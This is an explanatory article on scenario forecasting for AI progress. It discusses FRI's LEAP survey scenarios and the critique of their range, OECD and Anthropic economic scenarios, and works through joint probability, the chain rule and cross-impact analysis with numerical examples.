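# Scenario forecasting for AI: combining outcomes into alternative futures, scoring them, and comparing them with single-variable forecasts

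## What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast describes a few alternative futures, called scenarios, and gives each a probability. Each scenario specifies several facts together, such as how well AI writes software, does research, and handles physical work. The more familiar single-variable forecast covers one fact at a time.

Two questions from the same survey show how a scenario forecast differs from a single-variable forecast. In August and September 2025, a panel of experts estimated what percentage of US electricity would go to training and running AI systems in 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 4%, 7% and 12%, from a starting point of about 1%. Each answer is a single number that can later be compared with an estimate of actual consumption. Earlier that summer, the panel had been given three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate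 and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would by then choose each as the best match for the state of AI. No single measurement can settle which scenario fits best, so respondents have to consider AI's progress in laboratory work, programming and household robotics together, and whether these areas are likely to advance at the same pace.

Both questions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in full. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and four other groups about the same three worlds, and also asked what growth, employment and inequality would look like in each.

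### Why outcomes in AI move together

An outcome here is one checkable fact about the future, such as a benchmark score or a growth rate on a given date. Forecasting the important outcomes in AI separately loses information because they share causes. The computing power that trains a better programming model can also train a model that plans chemistry experiments, and a new training algorithm often works for both. Funding is also shared, so if investors lost patience, work on software, science and robots would probably all slow down.

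The reasons LEAP's panelists gave for their electricity forecasts contain many such links. Those with high forecasts cited rivalry with China and the capital that technology companies have committed to data centres, while those with low forecasts cited constraints on chips, permits, cooling water and transmission lines. Several also doubted the finances, and argued that AI would have to prove its economic and social worth quickly to justify so much building. A forecast of electricity use therefore includes an implicit forecast of how useful AI will become.

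One outcome can also help cause another. AI that handles long programming jobs can write the code for experiments on better AI, which may then run a laboratory or steer a robot. Economists have modeled similar loops. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Trammell and Korinek of theories in which AI automates both production and research. In these theories, new ideas and new capital each help produce more of the other, and growth can keep accelerating.

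However, the links do not all run in the same direction. Some panelists expected better chips and leaner models to hold electricity use down. Others expected cheaper computing to attract so much extra use that electricity consumption would rise regardless, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. A breakthrough in algorithms that improves AI's abilities would therefore lower its electricity use on the first view but raise it on the second. Abilities can also advance at different speeds. A housework robot needs hands, motors and practice in cluttered kitchens, none of which come directly from a model that is better at programming. In its instructions, FRI acknowledged that respondents might expect slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others, and asked them to choose the best overall match.

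### Probabilities, alone and together

An invented example helps to fix the vocabulary. A forecaster considers three outcomes for the end of 2030:

- **A:** AI does most software jobs that take a person several days. Probability: 40%.
- **B:** AI runs a laboratory largely alone. Probability: 30%.
- **C:** Robots do general housework. Probability: 20%.

These numbers don't come from a survey. Each is a *marginal probability*, the probability of one outcome taken alone. A forecast of one outcome, regardless of the others, is a *single-variable forecast*. Answers to the electricity question are also single-variable forecasts, but the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no.

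The *joint probability* of A and B, written P(A and B), is the probability that both come true. It cannot be calculated from the marginal probabilities alone. Our forecaster may think that a single advance in AI's ability to plan would deliver both the software and the laboratory, or she may think that companies will put their best researchers on software and neglect laboratories. She could give A 40% and B 30% in either case, but the pair is much more likely in the first.

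She needs a *conditional probability* to say which belief she holds. P(B | A), read "B given A", is the probability of B assuming that A happens. She can picture this by taking all the futures she considers possible, weighting each by how likely she finds it, and discarding those in which A fails. P(B | A) is the share of the remaining weight on futures where B happens. If that share is still 30%, A and B are independent. If it is higher or lower, there is *dependence* between them, meaning that learning one outcome changes the probability of the other. Dependence does not require that A cause B. If cheap computing power drives both, learning that A has happened makes B more likely, even if the laboratory never uses the software.

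A conditional forecast can be of an amount as well as an event, such as how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. An *unconditional forecast* makes no such assumption and averages over all the scenarios that the forecaster thinks possible; Karger and colleagues describe theirs as "all-things-considered". Averaging can hide disagreement about those scenarios. In their study, the median respondent in each of the five groups forecast annual US growth of 2.5%. One economist could arrive at that figure because she doubts that AI will improve much, and another because he expects remarkable AI that businesses take decades to adopt. Karger and colleagues call forecasts of AI's economic effects "unavoidably, joint forecasts" because they combine a view of what AI systems will be able to do with a view of how those systems will spread through the economy.

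One rule governs every combination of outcomes, however strong the dependence. A combination can never be likelier than its least likely part:

P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

This is the *conjunction rule*. Every future in which A, B and C all happen is also a future in which C happens, so the combination cannot be more probable than C alone. Adding a detail to a scenario can therefore lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. People tend to think the opposite because a detailed story feels more believable than a bare claim, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The rule also helps explain the wording of FRI's question. Each of its three worlds is described in several paragraphs of specific abilities, and the chance that 2030 matches any one of them in every detail is tiny. FRI asks which world fits best so that the three probabilities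 can still add up to 100%.

A set of forecasts has *coherence* if it obeys the laws of probability, though coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. The conjunction rule is one such law. Another is that if exactly one of several possibilities must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%. A group's combined forecasts can break these laws even when each member's forecasts obey them. If each panelist splits 100% among three worlds, the panel's average probabilities for those worlds will also add up to 100%, but the medians may not. Murphy and colleagues therefore report averages for the scenario question, though they use medians for most of the others.

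### Planning with scenarios and forecasting with them

Governments and companies used scenarios long before anyone attached probabilities to AI futures, and many still use them to test plans rather than to forecast. In this practice, called *scenario planning*, analysts describe several possible but uncomfortable futures, often without giving probabilities, and check how a plan would fare in each. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* does this for policymakers planning for AI. Its fifth scenario, "Take-Off", combines very fast progress with dangerous misaligned systems, strong economic growth and widespread job losses. A chart rates that future on six axes, with high ratings for capability and displacement and low ratings for security, cooperation and distribution. A minister can ask whether a retraining programme or a security rule would work in such a world without first deciding how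 likely that world is.

In *scenario forecasting*, forecasters give each scenario a probability that can later be scored. The scenarios therefore need a date, must be different enough for people to tell them apart afterwards, and must together cover every possible future. Someone also has to say in advance how to decide which of them happened. A planning scenario can be useful without meeting these requirements, because the test is whether it improved the plan. That test is hard to apply, and the evidence for scenario planning is mostly anecdotal, much of it from the oil company Shell.

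Without probabilities, readers of a scenario forecast can't decide how many resources to devote to each danger, and nobody can show that the writer was overconfident. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving probabilities out, because readers may prepare for the scenario labelled "most likely" and forget the rest. But in the public argument about how fast AI will move, where people make confident claims in both directions, being unable to identify overconfidence seems to me the more serious problem.

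Some projects fall between the two. For their AI Pathways project, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the non-profit Future of Life Institute first built four scenarios set in 2030, then collected probabilities on forecasting questions in a workshop. About 20 people took part, but each question drew only five or six forecasts on average, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the medians as authoritative. Energy analysts use "scenario" more narrowly still. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) changes its assumptions one at a time. It estimates that US data centres of all kinds will use 578 terawatt-hours in 2030 if less computing equipment is installed, and 782 if AI servers run harder and draw more power when idle. Each figure is an estimate of a single outcome under a given assumption, and doesn't include how likely that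 assumption is.

Scenario planning goes back to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, wrote descriptions of the future as if people living in it had written them. Gaston Berger developed a similar method in France to guide public policy. Pierre Wack introduced scenarios at Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock surprised companies that had planned around a single projected future. By 1983, 68% of large organisations surveyed were using the technique. AI forecasting developed separately, from surveys that asked experts when AI would reach a given milestone. Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, and most of them put human-level machine intelligence at least 50 years away. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice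 and Lee, 2019) combined the two approaches by replacing the single milestone with five scenarios.

They did so because "transformative AI", which they defined as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, was too ambiguous to forecast directly. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. Three of the scenarios concerned AI systems collectively, able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are paid for, at least as well as a typical person. The other two concerned a single broadly capable system, able to do 90% or 99% of them. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers at the 50% level were:

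| Scenario | Years from 2018 |
|---|---|
| AI systems collectively, 50% of tasks | 10 |
| AI systems collectively, 90% of tasks | 25 |
| One broadly capable system, 90% of tasks | 32.5 |
| AI systems collectively, 99% of tasks | 50 |
| One broadly capable system, 99% of tasks | 50 |

These are scenarios in a looser sense than FRI's, because they are stages that one world could pass through in turn. Nobody could have divided 100% among them, since a world where AI does 99% of tasks is also a world where it does 90%. This nesting is the most extreme form of dependence, and it allows a check on coherence. If one broad system can do 90% of tasks, then AI systems collectively can do 90% too, so the collective scenario cannot arrive later. The medians fit this order, but the averages put the collective scenario at about 65 years and the single system at about 61. A few very large answers can reverse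 the order of the averages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also dropped "never" answers separately for each question, so the two averages cover slightly different people.

The gap was wider in an earlier survey, from 2016, in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence and when they expected AI to outperform humans at all jobs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard the two questions as logically equivalent, yet the median answers were 45 years and 120 years. Results like these are a reason to be careful with any forecast that rests on one description of the future, since a change of wording can move the answer by decades.

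A survey can ask when a scenario will arrive or, as a separate question, which scenario will describe a given year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 wave of LEAP in which panelists forecast when a "rapid" scenario would arrive. The original question had asked which scenario would describe 2030.

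## Choosing the outcomes and drawing up the scenarios

Someone writing scenarios for forecasters has to choose which outcomes to include, what date they refer to, and whether they concern what AI can do or what people use it for. The writer also decides how many scenarios to offer, when a scenario counts as having happened (the *matching rule*), and whether respondents may answer "none of these". FRI's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is a good example of how these choices matter, because a critic and one of its authors have argued about them in public.

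### Which outcomes to include

The right list of outcomes depends on the research question, according to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024), a review of scenario methods for people who work on existential risk from AI. One example in the review is a paper by Hua and Belfield on whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. The outcomes they chose were how fast AI develops, how capable the systems are, which inputs matter most, how many companies or states are at the frontier, and whether these compete or cooperate.

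FRI wanted a general picture of AI's abilities, so its scenarios cover research, software, creative work, everyday assistance and robots, and leave out which companies or countries build the systems. The table condenses the scenarios, and Murphy and colleagues give the full text.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and quickly improves things like solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days, and creates bespoke cancer cures |
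| Software | Does about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Outperforms or equals every human freelancer |
| Creative work | Writes respectable short stories, and a 3-minute song as good as a major label's | Writes a novel that a publisher could release after normal editing | Writes a novel of Pulitzer standard and makes an album of Grammy-winning standard |
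| Everyday assistance | Handles well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and books a family holiday | Rebooks the holiday when flights are late, and runs business projects lasting several days | Negotiates book and film contracts, and manages a publishing company like a very good CEO |
| Robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same chores in any US home at human speed; cars drive themselves anywhere a person could | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world; cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

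Some of these outcomes would be fairly easy to check. A researcher could collect a sample of freelance programming jobs, give them to an AI system and count how many it completed. Listeners could judge a song without knowing who made it. Others leave more room for argument, such as whether a laboratory's inventions are "improvements rather than revolutions", as the moderate scenario requires.

The descriptions also include limits on what AI can do. In the slow scenario, no car can drive itself everywhere, and full-length AI-written novels still need heavy rewriting. A world with excellent robot taxis but little other progress in AI would be too advanced for the slow scenario and not advanced enough for the moderate one.

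### The date, and the standard to judge by

FRI chose the end of 2030 as its end date. An earlier date would let forecasters learn their results sooner but give the three worlds less time to diverge, while a later one would delay the results and make the outcomes harder for respondents to picture. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, also stops at 2030, largely because its model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

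Scenarios for the same year may refer to different dates. Korinek and colleagues report results for January 2030, while FRI will put its question to the panel in December 2030. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, extrapolates AI's abilities to the middle of that year. In the fastest of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the US economy is growing by 15% a year, so eleven months would make a large difference.

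The standard of comparison also needs a fixed date. By 2030, programmers and novelists may do better work because they use AI, which would make "as good as a human" a harder test each year. FRI avoids this by comparing AI with the professionals, record labels and publishers of 2025.

### What AI can do, or what people use it for

FRI's scenarios describe capability. Its instructions warn respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep capable systems out of use. An ability counts as achieved if an AI system exists that has it and meets two conditions:

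- **Cost:** the computing costs no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional who spends the same amount of time attempting the task.
- **Reliability:** the standard depends on the context, but the system should typically be at least as reliable as people who did the task professionally in 2025.

The cost condition can be read in two ways. Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and needs eight hours for a job that AI finishes in ten minutes. If "the same amount of time" means the programmer's eight hours, the AI can use up to $480 of computing. If it means the AI's ten minutes, the limit is $10. The condition also covers only computing, so a household robot could qualify however much its hardware costs.

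Asking about capability rather than use keeps a forecaster's view of the technology separate from her view of businesses and regulators, and Karger and colleagues rely on this separation in their study. But capability is harder to observe than use. Surveys and company accounts record how much people use AI, while the most capable system in December 2030 may be one that a company has not released.

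Economic statistics can't easily separate capability from adoption either. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can help with, multiplied by how often people use it for those tasks. If AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it 40% of the time, it is involved in 12% of the work. The result is also 12% if AI can help with 48% of tasks and people use it 25% of the time. AI is much more capable in the second case, but if the gain per task is the same, growth in the model is the same in both.

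### Three descriptions for 243 combinations

If each of the five areas can reach a slow, moderate or rapid level, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. FRI describes the three in which every area is at the same level. The other 240 mix levels, and a mixture seems the most likely result because AI has developed unevenly so far. Adding scenarios would cover more mixtures, but each one would add several paragraphs to surveys that already took LEAP's experts a median of 44 minutes.

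The matching rule determines how to classify futures that mix elements of different scenarios. The strictest rule requires every element of a scenario to come true. This limits disputes to individual facts, but most futures then match no scenario, so the question needs a "none of these" option, to which forecasters would probably assign most of the probability. A looser rule requires a minimum number of elements, such as three areas out of five. It accepts some mixtures, but a future with two areas at the rapid level, two at the moderate and one at the slow would still match no scenario.

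Under FRI's "best match" rule, every future belongs to one of the three scenarios, so a "none of these" option is logically unnecessary. Even a future in which AI stops improving altogether would count as slow. However, the rule doesn't specify how much weight each area should get, and the weighting can determine which scenario matches best.

Panelists who agree on every fact about AI can still choose different scenarios because they weight the areas differently. Suppose that by December 2030 AI has reached the rapid level in research and software, moderate in creative work and everyday assistance, and slow in robotics. If slow scores 0, moderate 1 and rapid 2, a panelist who weights the five areas equally gets an average of 1.2 and chooses moderate. A second panelist thinks research and software matter most, so she gives each 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally. She gets about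 1.7 and chooses rapid. A third gives robotics 70% because he thinks physical work will change daily life most, and splits the rest equally. He gets 0.45 and chooses slow.

Without fixed weights, respondents have to forecast the panel's priorities as well as AI's abilities. FRI could prevent this by publishing weights, but it would then have to defend them, including how much a novel should count relative to a dishwasher.

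### Whether the slow scenario is slow enough

In November 2025, soon after FRI released its first results, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the range of the three scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. She argued that even the slowest scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. In that scenario, AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and makes songs as good as a major label's. Robots also do household chores by 2030, and Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect such robots until mid-2032. That comparison is loose, since the scenario's robots work only in some homes and need occasional help, and she acknowledged that it depended on how one reads the scenario.

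Bouchard was concerned about *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards the values a question presents. A panelist who expects AI to stagnate might read three descriptions, all with substantial progress, and conclude that informed people consider this the reasonable range. He would then give the moderate scenario a higher probability than he otherwise would have. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one with little or no progress.

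Connacher Murphy, first author on the LEAP paper, replied beneath Bouchard's post in a personal capacity. Murphy argued that "best match" already covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and that the panelists can understand that. Murphy also argued that more scenarios would lengthen the survey and tire respondents, who would then give worse answers. Some people, Murphy said, had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. But Murphy agreed that FRI should have included the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

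The reply shows that a panelist who expects stagnation has a correct answer available, but not that the descriptions had no effect on his probabilities. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI that year, tried to address this using the results. The average expert had given the slow scenario only 28% (a share of the panel's future votes, which led to a separate dispute over whether such shares are probabilities). Tereick reasoned that experts would have given it more if most of them had thought it required a great deal of progress.

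Bouchard replied that the same argument would work whatever the result. If the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could have said that respondents had seen through the framing. She is right that you can't tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. FRI would need to split the panel randomly in half, give each half a different version, and compare the answers.

There is reason to expect the framing of the question to affect the forecasts. Bouchard cited a 2023 FRI survey in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. Murphy thought this was a particular problem with very small probabilities, which is plausible, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing.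 Even a far smaller effect on the scenario question could move several percentage points from the slow scenario to the moderate one.

Another difficulty is that people disagree about what AI can already do, as the complaint that it had already reached the slow scenario suggests. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional. While 24% said it already could, 27% said it never would. People who disagree this much will read the same scenario very differently. FRI had tried versions of its question with a section on current capabilities, but Murphy noted that such additions lengthen the survey.

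In hindsight, Tereick suggested adding an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios. This would have shown how much of the 28% came from people who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes. It would also have been more informative than a plain "none of these" option, which would combine stagnation, uneven progress, and progress far beyond the rapid scenario.

Murphy's other defence was that LEAP asks many questions, some of which cover a wider range. One is based on the writer Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which rates inventions by their effect on society. Respondents divide their probability for AI's impact by 2040 among six levels, from a leading brand of windscreen wipers up to an event comparable to the rise of humans. But FRI considers the answer inherently subjective and will never resolve the question, so the forecasts can't be scored.

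### Grids and morphological analysis

Scenario writers often start with two factors and combine two extremes of each into a grid of four worlds. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is about two such factors, the advance of AI and trends in talent. A simple grid on that subject could combine fast or slow AI progress with a workforce that has or lacks the right skills.

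A grid is easy to score if each factor has a measurable threshold. Two measurements then place the future in exactly one of the four cells, so scoring needs no panel of judges and no "none of these" option. The forecaster's four probabilities also show whether she thinks the factors are linked. However, the grid covers only those two factors, and a world that barely crosses a threshold counts the same as one that goes far past it.

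Adding factors quickly makes a grid unmanageable. Katzke estimates that people can reason directly about four to six factors at most. Hua and Belfield's five factors produced 486 combinations, so they assessed competition law against each factor separately. This approach misses any effect that depends on a combination of factors. For example, Katzke combines three dates for the arrival of AGI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Someone might prefer a late arrival in general but an early one if safety turned out to be easy.

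*Morphological analysis* lets analysts handle more factors. They list the factors and the possible states of each, strike out combinations they consider inconsistent, and build scenarios from the rest. Suppose the factors are whether AI progress stalls or continues, whether investment collapses or grows, and whether household robots stay rare or become common. That gives eight combinations. If the analysts decide that robots can't become common while progress stalls, they remove two. If they also decide that investors won't keep paying for stalled technology, they remove a third, leaving five.

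Deleting a combination is itself a forecast, because it sets that combination's probability to zero. Hobbs and colleagues consider the last of the deleted combinations entirely possible, since progress could stall for technical reasons while investment stays high. If an analyst wrongly deletes a combination, forecasters cannot assign it any probability.

Analysts need a computer when there are many factors. Kilian and colleagues, whose study Katzke describes, listed 14 factors with 47 possible states in total, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor and used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters in the answers. Katzke notes that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts' forecasts do. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues combined morphological analysis with expert consultation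 to produce five scenarios for European policymakers and others who have to make decisions under uncertainty.

Later readers can check a scenario by recording the state of each listed factor and counting how many the scenario got right. But four or five scenarios cover only a few of the combinations that haven't been ruled out, so their probabilities can't add up to 100% without a "best match" rule or an option for everything else. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* comes with a warning that the future may involve elements from all of its scenarios, so a forecaster would need to know which scenario such a future counts towards.

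### The OECD's scales

Hobbs and colleagues describe four futures for AI in 2030:

- **Progress Stalls:** AI remains roughly as capable as in 2025, and usually needs detailed prompts and human checks.
- **Progress Slows:** AI quickly does well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days.
- **Progress Continues:** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, but still struggles to keep learning from experience.
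- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks, while robots mostly still lag behind.

The first of these is close to the scenario that Bouchard found missing from FRI's question. Hobbs and colleagues considered evidence up to October 2025 and the views of experts they consulted. They concluded that they could not rule out any of the four scenarios, but gave no probabilities.

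They also rate each future on nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, and the leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep advancing at their current relative speeds. Each scenario also has two variants in which progress is uneven, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

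With ratings like these, a panel in 2030 could calculate the "best match" by rating AI on the nine scales and finding the scenario with the closest scores, using weights published beforehand. Experts would still have to assign the ratings, and with only five levels on each scale, AI could improve a good deal without moving up a level. Hobbs and colleagues describe their ratings as hypothetical and approximate.

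Hobbs and colleagues give more precise estimates of task length, measured by how long a human expert would need for tasks that AI completes more than half the time. For the "Progress Stalls" scenario, they assumed that AI would level off at double the lengths measured at the time, which gives four hours for software and four minutes for navigating websites by mid-2030. Researchers can check these estimates directly against benchmarks, one ability at a time.

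### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues define their three scenarios by numerical inputs to an economic model. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those. The scenarios differ in how fast AI and its use advance, and in how disruptive AI is for workers. The table gives the main inputs and some of the results for the US in 2030.

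| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on a task done with AI | 35% | 57% | more than double |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results** | | | |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

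Other inputs include how many new tasks AI creates for people and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant for comparing the consequences of different assumptions.

Unlike a set of written scenarios, a model can handle answers that mix levels from different scenarios. In the August 2026 survey, the median answers put AI's abilities between the substantial and extreme scenarios, and its use at the substantial level. On whether AI would replace workers or assist them, the median was close to the modest scenario. Someone with those views would have to choose the nearest description in a question like FRI's. Korinek and colleagues instead ran each respondent's combination through the model, and the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than it would have been without AI.

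That 8.6% could never be checked directly, because nobody will observe the 2030 economy without AI. Growth and unemployment are easier to check because governments publish both, but matching figures wouldn't show that the scenario's assumptions about AI were right. When Korinek and colleagues varied only how readily the economy supplies new capital, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranged from 21% to 43%, and average wages ranged from 9% below the path without AI to 30% above it. The model also leaves out business cycles, and a recession could lower growth in any of the scenarios.

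To turn these scenarios into a forecasting question, someone would have to add boundaries between them. With boundaries halfway between the growth figures, growth below 3.9% would count as modest and growth above 10.4% as extreme. Anyone could then score the forecasts from official data, but they would be single-variable forecasts of economic growth.

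## Calculating how likely a combination of outcomes is

The forecaster from the earlier example gives 40% to A (long software jobs), 30% to B (AI-run laboratories) and 20% to C (housework robots). If these outcomes are independent, she can find the probability that all three happen by multiplying:

0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.024, or 2.4%

But all three depend on the same chips, algorithms and investors, so independence is a poor assumption.

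### What the marginal probabilities leave open

If A happens in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, B in 30 and C in 20, then by the conjunction rule all three can happen together in at most 20. They happen together in exactly 20 if A and B both happen in every future where C does.

The three outcomes might never happen together. They occur in 40, 30 and 20 of the 100 futures, which adds up to only 90, so they could all occur in different futures. Given only the marginal probabilities, the probability of all three happening together can therefore be anything from 0 to 20%.

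The lower limit isn't always zero. If the marginal probabilities were 90%, 80% and 70%, A would fail in 10 futures, B in 20 and C in 30. At most 60 futures would then contain a failure, leaving at least 40 in which everything happens. The general rule, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds, is:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − 2) ≤ P(A and B and C) ≤ the smallest of P(A), P(B) and P(C)

Similar reasoning gives limits for other combinations. In the forecaster's example, the probability that none of the outcomes happens can range from 10% to 60%. The probability that at least two happen can range from 0% to 45%, because the 100 futures contain 90 successes in total, so at most 45 futures can contain two or more.

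### Adding a shared cause

Suppose the forecaster thinks that AI progress will be either fast or slow, and that its speed affects all three outcomes:

| | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 25% | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| Slow world | 75% | 25% | 15% | 6.67% |
| Weighted average | | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Her marginal probabilities haven't changed. For A, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.40. Within each world she treats the outcomes as independent, so she can multiply. All three happen with probability 38.25% in the fast world and 0.25% in the slow one:

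0.25 × 0.3825 + 0.75 × 0.0025 = 0.0975, or 9.75%

This is four times the 2.4% she would get by assuming the outcomes are independent, and almost all of it comes from the fast world. The probability that none of the three outcomes happens also rises, from 33.6% to 45%, because the slow world makes all of them less likely at once.

| Outcomes that happen | If independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
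| None | 33.6% | 45% |
| Exactly one | 45.2% | 29.75% |
| Exactly two | 18.8% | 15.5% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.75% |

The expected number of outcomes is 0.9 in both columns. Single-variable forecasts of A, B and C would be the same under either view, but the joint forecasts could score differently.

The matching rule affects the scenario's probability at least as much as the dependence does. If the scenario counts as having happened when at least two of the three outcomes occur, its probability is 21.2% under independence and 25.25% with the shared cause. Loosening the rule from "all three" to "at least two" adds 18.8 percentage points under independence and 15.5 with the shared cause. Adding the shared cause raises the probability by 7.35 points under the strict rule and about 4 under the loose one.

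A "best match" rule can be equivalent to the loose rule. Suppose respondents choose between two descriptions, one in which A, B and C all happen and one in which none does. If the three outcomes count equally, any future with at least two of them fits the first description better. Two forecasters who agree on every probability could give "the scenario" 25% and 10% because they read the matching rule differently.

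### The chain rule

The fast and slow worlds are one way to express dependence. A forecaster who doesn't want to name a cause can instead ask herself a series of conditional questions and multiply the answers:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, and it holds whether or not the outcomes are independent. Each question considers only the futures in which the earlier outcomes have happened. With the shared cause, the numbers are:

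40% × 46.9% × 52% = 9.75%

The conditional probabilities are high because each success is evidence that progress is fast. The probability of the fast world rises from 25% to 53% if the forecaster assumes A, and to 85% if she assumes both A and B. She should therefore give housework robots a probability of 52% instead of 20% once she assumes both.

The method needs only one probability per outcome, but the later ones are difficult to estimate because an expert has to imagine a world where AI already writes the software and runs the laboratory, then work out what else would be different there. If she revises her probabilities only half as far as she should, she gives B 38.4% and C 36%, and the combined probability falls to 5.5%.

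She can check her answers by asking the questions in another order. If she starts with C, the correct numbers are 20% for C, 60% for B given C, and 81.25% for A given B and C, which also multiply to 9.75%. If the two orders give different products, at least one of her answers is wrong.

One chain gives the probability of one combination. To find the probability of "at least two", the forecaster also needs the probabilities of the three combinations in which exactly two outcomes happen. Three yes-or-no outcomes have eight combinations, so a complete forecast requires seven probabilities, and the eighth is whatever brings the total to 100%. Ten outcomes would require 1,023 probabilities, and FRI's five areas at three levels each would require 242. No panel will answer that many questions, so the other methods use fewer judgements and fill in the rest with assumptions.

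### Cross-impact analysis

*Cross-impact analysis* asks experts about outcomes in pairs. The futures researchers Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, they wanted to know whether forecasts could be based on "perceptions about how future events may interact". Their first version was a card game in which a special die decided whether each event happened, and each event changed the chances of others. Programmers at UCLA turned it into a computer program in 1968. A typical analysis has five steps:

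1. The analysts choose the events. Gordon recommended between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the marginal probability of each event.
3. For each pair, experts estimate how likely the second event would be if the first happened, and the reverse. Ten events need 90 such estimates, and forty need 1,560.
4. The analysts check the estimates for contradictions and ask the experts to revise them.
5. A computer picks an event at random, decides by a random draw whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the others. It continues until it has decided every event, then starts again. After thousands of runs, the share in which a combination appeared is the estimate of its probability.

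Analysts can then change the probability of one event, such as a new regulation, and run the program again to see which other events the change affects.

The fourth step is necessary because experts easily contradict themselves. Suppose the forecaster says B has a 60% probability if A happens. A and B then happen together in 24 of the 100 futures. Since B happens in 30, the probability of A if B happens has to be 24/30, or 80%. If the forecaster gives 60% for this probability too, the estimates are inconsistent.

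Other contradictions appear only when three outcomes are involved. Suppose she gives these answers:

- **B given A: 60%.** An AI that handles long software jobs could probably plan experiments.
- **B given C: 80%.** Robots that can do housework could probably handle laboratory equipment.
- **A given C: 40%.** This is the same as A's marginal probability, because she sees no link between housework robots and software.

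Each answer is possible by itself, but the three are inconsistent. They imply that A and B happen together in 24 futures, B and C in 16, and A and C in 8. B happens in only 30 futures. Of those, 24 include A and 16 include C. These add up to 40, so at least 10 futures must include both A and C, which is more than the 8 she gave. She has to accept some link between software and housework robots, or weaken one of the other two links.

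Consistent answers about pairs still don't determine how likely all three outcomes are. With the shared cause, A and B happen together in 18.75% of futures, A and C in 14%, and B and C in 12%. All three can't happen more often than the rarest pair, so the upper limit is 12%. C happens in only 20% of futures, but the 14% it shares with A and the 12% it shares with B add up to 26%, so all three must happen together in at least 6%. Knowing the pairs narrows the range from 0–20% to 6–12%, which contains the correct answer of 9.75%.

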